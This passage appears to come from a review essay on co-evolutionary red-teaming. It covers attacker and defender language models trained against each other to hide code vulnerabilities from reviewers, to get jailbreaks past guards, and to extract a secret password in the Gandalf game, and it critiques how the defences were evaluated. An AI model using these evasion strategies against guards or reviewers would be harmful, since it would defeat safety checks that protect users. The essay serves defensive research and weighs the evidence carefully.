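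At the end, the researchers keep only the highest-rated defender at the best point in training. The results therefore describe a single policy that someone could deploy and don't rely on drawing a different defender for every review.

### Comparing attackers on the same task

The population has a second use that has little to do with variety. Reinforcement learning requires judging whether a reward was better or worse than expected. A common approach compares it with the average reward in the batch, but some tasks are much easier than others, so an attacker can beat the average by doing well or by getting an easy task.

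Pahwa and colleagues instead give two attackers the same task against the same frozen defenders and compare their rewards. In an invented example from their paper, the defenders' average confidence is 0.68 for the first attacker's change and 0.32 for the second's, giving rewards of 0.32 and 0.68. The first attacker's credit is therefore 0.32 − 0.68 = −0.36, and the second's is +0.36. If the batch average had been 0.2, the usual method would have given both attackers positive credit. Defenders are compared in the same way, with two of them reviewing the same change.

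With m policies on the same task, each policy's credit is its own reward minus the average reward of the other m − 1. Subtracting that average removes the task's difficulty, but it adds the noise in the other policies' rewards. If ρ is the correlation between rewards on the same task, then compared with using the batch average, the variance of the credit changes by a factor of

(1 − ρ) × m / (m − 1)

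For two policies, the comparison reduces the variance of the credit only if the correlation ρ is above 0.5. The measured correlation was 0.60, which predicts that the variance will fall to 0.80 times its original value. It fell to 0.77 times, a modest reduction in noise.

### How much came from the population?

The defenders trained on one web application and then reviewed code from four others, written in programming languages the first didn't use. The table shows balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of vulnerable changes the defender flags and the share of harmless changes it lets through. Random guessing would score about 50%.

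| Training | Training application | Four unseen applications |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised training only | 74.0% | 59.3% |
| Defenders learn against a frozen attacker | – | 60.8% |
| One attacker and one defender | 81.0% | 61.4% |
| Four separate pairs, whose defenders vote | 83.2% | 62.2% |
| Population, credit from the batch average | 85.4% | 62.5% |
| Population, credit from the policy's own second attempt | 83.8% | 62.4% |
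| Full method without the diversity mechanism | – | 63.6% |
| Full method | 87.0% | 64.8% |

On unseen applications, the full method beat a single pair by 3.4 points. Using a population with ordinary credit added 1.1 points, and changing how the learners received credit, by comparing policies on the same task, added the other 2.3. The 1.1-point gain is only about twice the typical uncertainty in these comparisons. Four pairs that trained separately and then voted did almost as well as the population with ordinary credit, although voting requires running four defenders for every review.

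This may understate the benefit of extra opponents because the budget was fixed. A lone attacker wrote all 2,000 changes, while each of four attackers wrote about 500, so the population had to make up for each member getting a quarter of the practice. Vinitsky and colleagues' experiments with robot adversaries had the same problem. Neither study tested whether the gap would grow if every member trained for as long as a single adversary.

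The two effects are also hard to separate completely, because the full method needs at least two policies to compare. A single policy could instead attempt the same task twice and compare the results. Pahwa and colleagues tried this inside the population and got 62.4%, no better than ordinary credit. They think this is because second attempts use up the budget, so each policy saw 250 tasks twice instead of 500 once. The disadvantage of second attempts did shrink from 3.5 points to 1.2 as the budget grew. They didn't try second attempts with a single pair, which would have shown more directly how much of the gain requires a population.

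They describe the population as "a precondition for peer-relative credit rather than an independent source of gain", which seems fair based on the code results.

### Did the attackers need to adapt or differ?

A frozen attacker gave 60.8%, four points below the full method. Most of the gain over supervised training disappeared, but 1.5 of the 5.5 points remained, so Pahwa and colleagues slightly overstate the result when they conclude that the gain "vanishes against a frozen opponent".

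It is less clear that adaptation was the reason. The frozen attacker was a single policy from the start of training that had never trained against a defender, whereas the learning attackers became stronger and more varied. Hill's board-game experiment had a similar flaw. A fairer comparison would freeze the four attackers at the end of training and train a new defender against them. If that defender did as well as the full method, strong and varied opponents would be enough, even if they stopped adapting.

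The evidence about diversity is more direct. Removing the periodic replacement of weak members, along with the diversity score that helps decide which ones to replace, lowered performance by 1.2 points. Without them, the attackers used about three of six broad ways to disguise a change, down from more than five. Five of twelve runs collapsed into a trivial strategy, compared with one of twelve for the full method. The policies' rewards also became more similar, with a correlation of 0.86. By the formula above, this should have made the credit less noisy, so noise can't explain the drop. More likely, comparing two attackers is less informative when they do the same thing.

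The experiment removes the diversity score and the replacement of weak members together, so it doesn't show which mattered more. How the replacements are made seems to matter little, since copying a strong member worked almost as well as randomly altering one or blending two. Pahwa and colleagues didn't test any population larger than four.

More varied training code helped more than extra opponents did. Adding six applications and five classes of weakness raised accuracy on the unseen applications by 2.8 points, from 64.8% to 67.6%, whereas adding attackers and defenders with ordinary credit raised it by 1.1 points.

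A second experiment used a model with nine billion parameters that could search an entire code repository. It was tested on VulnGym, a collection of real, published vulnerabilities not used in training. The model succeeded only if it located both where untrusted input enters the program and where it does harm. It found 10 of 172 vulnerabilities after supervised training, 14 after training with a single pair, 16 with a population and ordinary credit, and 18 with the full method. With the additional applications, the full method raised this to 23. The methods ranked in the same order as before, but most of the differences between successive methods were only a few vulnerabilities, and the final model still missed 149.

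### Was there really an arms race?

The attackers fooled the current defenders about 14% of the time throughout training. A flat score can't show whether either side improved, so Pahwa and colleagues also tested each side against frozen opponents from the start of training. Both sides had improved, with the attackers' success against the first defenders rising from 19% to 37% and the defenders' accuracy against the first attackers rising from 62% to 89%.

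In an earlier experiment by Pahwa and colleagues, two language models played 36 rounds without changing their weights, adapting only through written notes about what had worked. Over six stages, the attacker's success rate went from 50% to 25%, 75%, 67%, 50% and finally zero. Each stage contained only two to four vulnerable changes, so an attacker with a constant 45% chance of success could easily produce the same pattern, even though it looks like an attacker finding a trick and a defender learning to stop it. The team ran that calculation and decided not to claim that the curve showed adaptation.

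The larger experiment also has a limit that more training would not remove. The attacker learns to hide known classes of weakness at places the researchers have already shown to be exploitable, but it can't invent a new class or spread a weakness across several changes. The defender therefore trains only on known kinds of weakness hidden in new ways.

False alarms would also be a problem in practice. On the training application, the defender caught 84% of vulnerable changes and wrongly flagged 10% of harmless ones. At these rates, if one change in twenty were vulnerable, fewer than a third of the defender's alerts would be real. If one in a hundred were vulnerable, about 8% of alerts would be real.

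### Guards against jailbreaks

Pahwa and colleagues then applied the same method to jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a language model to give help it should refuse. Attackers rewrite harmful requests, and a guard decides whether each prompt reaches a separate, frozen model. Because the model's answers can't be checked by running a program, a classifier judges whether they are harmful. The final tests used different classifiers to make sure the guard hadn't merely learned the first one's quirks.

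The next table gives the share of 1,725 test prompts that passed the guard and led to a harmful answer, and the share of 250 safe prompts that the system refused.

| Guard | Attack success | Safe prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.0% | 2.1% |
| Supervised training only | 9.2% | 3.5% |
| WildGuard, a published guard of the same size | 8.9% | 4.2% |
| One attacker and one guard | 8.2% | 3.7% |
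| Four separate pairs, whose guards vote | 6.4% | 3.8% |
| Population, credit from the batch average | 5.9% | 3.9% |
| Full method | 4.6% | 3.8% |

Supervised training accounted for nearly all of the drop in attack success from 36.0%. Co-evolution then halved the remaining rate without refusing more safe requests. About half of the test prompts are harmless, so these percentages understate how often attacks succeed on harmful prompts. On the harmful prompts alone, attack success fell from 72.0% without a guard to 9.2% with the full method.

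The population helped more here than it did for code. It reduced attack success by 2.3 points compared with a single pair, and the new form of credit reduced it by another 1.3. For code, the new form of credit helped more than the population did. The experiments don't explain this difference, so the claim that credit matters more than population size may not hold in general. As with code, four separately trained guards that voted also provided most of the population's benefit.

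The test prompts come from a fixed collection, so these results are weak evidence of how well the guard would resist someone who adapts to it. Pahwa and colleagues therefore also measured how often the attackers from the end of training succeeded against several guards.

| Guard | Success of the final attackers |
|---|---|
| Co-evolved guard, a quarter of the way through training | 38.2% |
| Co-evolved guard, halfway through | 31.5% |
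| WildGuard | 27.8% |
| Guard trained against a frozen attacker | 18.6% |
| Co-evolved guard, end of training | 9.3% |

The attackers had learned something general, because their success rate against WildGuard, which they never trained against, rose from 12.4% at the start of training to 27.8%. The paper adds that 27.8% is 3.1 times the success rate of the published test prompts against the same guard. The two rates aren't directly comparable, because all the attackers' prompts are harmful and only half of the published ones are. On the harmful published prompts alone, WildGuard's failure rate would be about 18%, so the increase is closer to 1.6 times, which is still a large advantage for attackers that learn over a fixed test.

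The final guard also did better against attackers from earlier in training than against the final ones, so it hadn't forgotten old tactics. But the 9.3% was measured against attackers that had trained alongside the guard. Because the guard kept changing, they had little time to adapt to its final version. None of these tests involved training a new attacker against the frozen final guard, and neither did the tests on code.

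Such a test would require little computation. After the initial supervised training, a jailbreak run takes about six hours on a machine with four graphics processors, so an attack with ten times that much computation would finish in two and a half days. Limited computing power is therefore a much weaker excuse for not running the test here than it is in Go.

### One model in both roles

Self-RedTeam, introduced by Mickel Liu and colleagues in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025), is simpler still. One language model plays both attacker and defender, so the method needs no population or separate opponent. The model can use what it learns about attacking when it defends. As with self-play generally, the risk is that the model may never generate an attack it isn't already prepared for.

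The attackers and defenders in the code and jailbreak experiments may share some of this problem, because all of them are small modifications of one model. Pahwa and colleagues note that this gives their attackers an advantage over outsiders, who know less about the guard. That makes the guard's training harder in one way, but an outsider using a different model may try attacks that none of the four attackers would. They didn't test one model in both roles, so their experiments can't show whether separating attacker from defender helps. They also didn't test attackers built on different models, which would vary more than four adapters of the same model.

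### A varied set of attackers against a combined defence

Another way to get variety is to have a language model write the policies as programs. *Foundation Model Self-Play* (Dharna, Lu and Clune, 2025) tested this on a version of Gandalf, a game in which a language model holds a secret password and an attacker tries to extract it. Each attacker is a short program that contains a message to send and a procedure for recovering the password from the reply.

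The game has seven levels. The first has no protection, and the second only tells the model to keep the secret. Levels 3 and 4 check the model's replies, levels 5 and 6 check incoming messages, and level 7 combines all four checks. The researchers compared four ways of searching for attackers, each producing 300 programs. The first repeatedly improves a single attacker. The second looks only for new kinds of attacker, regardless of how well they perform. The third is a quality-diversity search, which keeps the best attacker of each kind. The fourth, a control, generates new programs without using results from the game.

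| Search method | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 | Level 6 | Level 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality-diversity | 70% | 70% | 100% | 90% | 0% |
| Novelty only | 25% | 80% | 100% | 75% | 0% |
| Improving one attacker | 70% | 60% | 95% | 60% | 0% |
| No feedback | 15% | 15% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

(Every method won all its games on the first two levels. The figures are medians over four runs.)

Feedback made the biggest difference. Diversity helped on some levels, especially level 6, but a single line of attackers still got past every defence except the last. Each method had only four runs, so the smaller differences are weak evidence.

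At level 7, the attackers could collectively beat every check, but no single attacker could beat all of them at once. Attacks that passed the checks on incoming messages tended to produce replies that the other checks would catch, while attacks that produced safe-looking replies tended to use messages that were easy to detect. Beating the combined defence requires one attacker with all the skills, but the search produced specialists and did not combine their skills. Dharna and colleagues call this an open challenge.

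If a diverse population of attackers fails against a combined defence, a defender can't be sure the defence is strong, because each attacker may be missing one piece of a successful attack. These attackers came from 300 attempts with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model. A more capable model, or a person who compared two of the specialist attackers, might see how to combine them.

Dharna and colleagues then had the same methods write new defenders, which had to keep answering harmless questions. Within ten attempts, every method, including the control without feedback, produced defenders that stopped all 18 selected attackers. The researchers suggest that defence is easier than attack in this game, and that self-play would probably fix vulnerabilities as soon as it found them.

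The experiment doesn't support that much optimism. The 18 attackers were fixed, so the defenders only had to stop attacks that already existed. KataGo's developers had also done that before a newly trained attacker beat their defences. Starting the search for defenders from levels 3 to 6 also made the task easier, because combining those four gives level 7, which the attackers already couldn't beat. To test the researchers' suggestion, someone would need to run another round of attacks against the new defenders, then another round of defence, and see whether the holes get harder to find.

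### Attackers that move second

*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports that stronger adaptive attacks get past defences against both jailbreaks and prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that a language model reads, such as a web page. Co-evolved guards wouldn't necessarily fail in the same way, but most of their results come from tests against attacks that already existed.

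Changing the type of attack can matter as much as changing its strength. In *MAGIC* (2026), Xiaoyu Wen and colleagues trained separate attacker and defender models against each other. The defender was the model that answers the user, not a guard in front of it. Pahwa and colleagues cite two of the paper's results: training cut the attacker's success rate from 36.5% to 2.3% when it had one message, but only from 94.9% to 85.4% when it could continue the conversation over several messages. A larger population wouldn't necessarily fix this weakness against longer conversations if every attacker in it could send only one message.

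The most ambitious plan for using populations in this area has not yet been carried out. Raj and Deb (2026), in *Hardening Agentic Web Populations Through Multi-Criterion Competitive Co-Evolution*, propose using a method from military wargames to protect AI agents that operate on the open web. Attackers and guards would form two populations and take turns evolving. Every attacker would face every guard, and each policy would have several scores instead of one. A guard, for instance, should block harmful requests without refusing harmless ones, so the method would keep guards that balance these goals differently.

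Raj and Deb also suggest a way to measure how much pressure each side is under. They would estimate how well a side could do against a cooperative opponent, then subtract how well it does after co-evolution. For a guard, the difference would show how much usefulness it loses because attackers exist. That could help a developer decide whether a guard is worth its false alarms.

The paper doesn't test this method on language models, and it acknowledges obstacles to doing so. With 50 attackers and 50 guards, each generation would need 2,500 matches. A match takes little compute in a wargame simulator, but here each one needs at least one call to a language model. The paper also leaves open whether taking turns still works when many groups of attackers and guards evolve on different schedules. According to the paper, combining scores across all opponents should prevent a guard from overfitting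 to one attacker. But if combining means averaging, a guard that stops 49 attackers and always loses to the fiftieth would still score very well, and a real attacker could get through using only the fiftieth attacker's method. The paper doesn't discuss this problem.

Evolving strong attacks leaves the user with a collection of them. Raj and Deb recommend restricting access to the attackers and reporting how well the defenders resist attacks instead of publishing the prompts. An outside team can still test a guard without the old attackers, but it needs access to the finished guard, enough attempts to learn from, and permission to try attacks that the training population never used.
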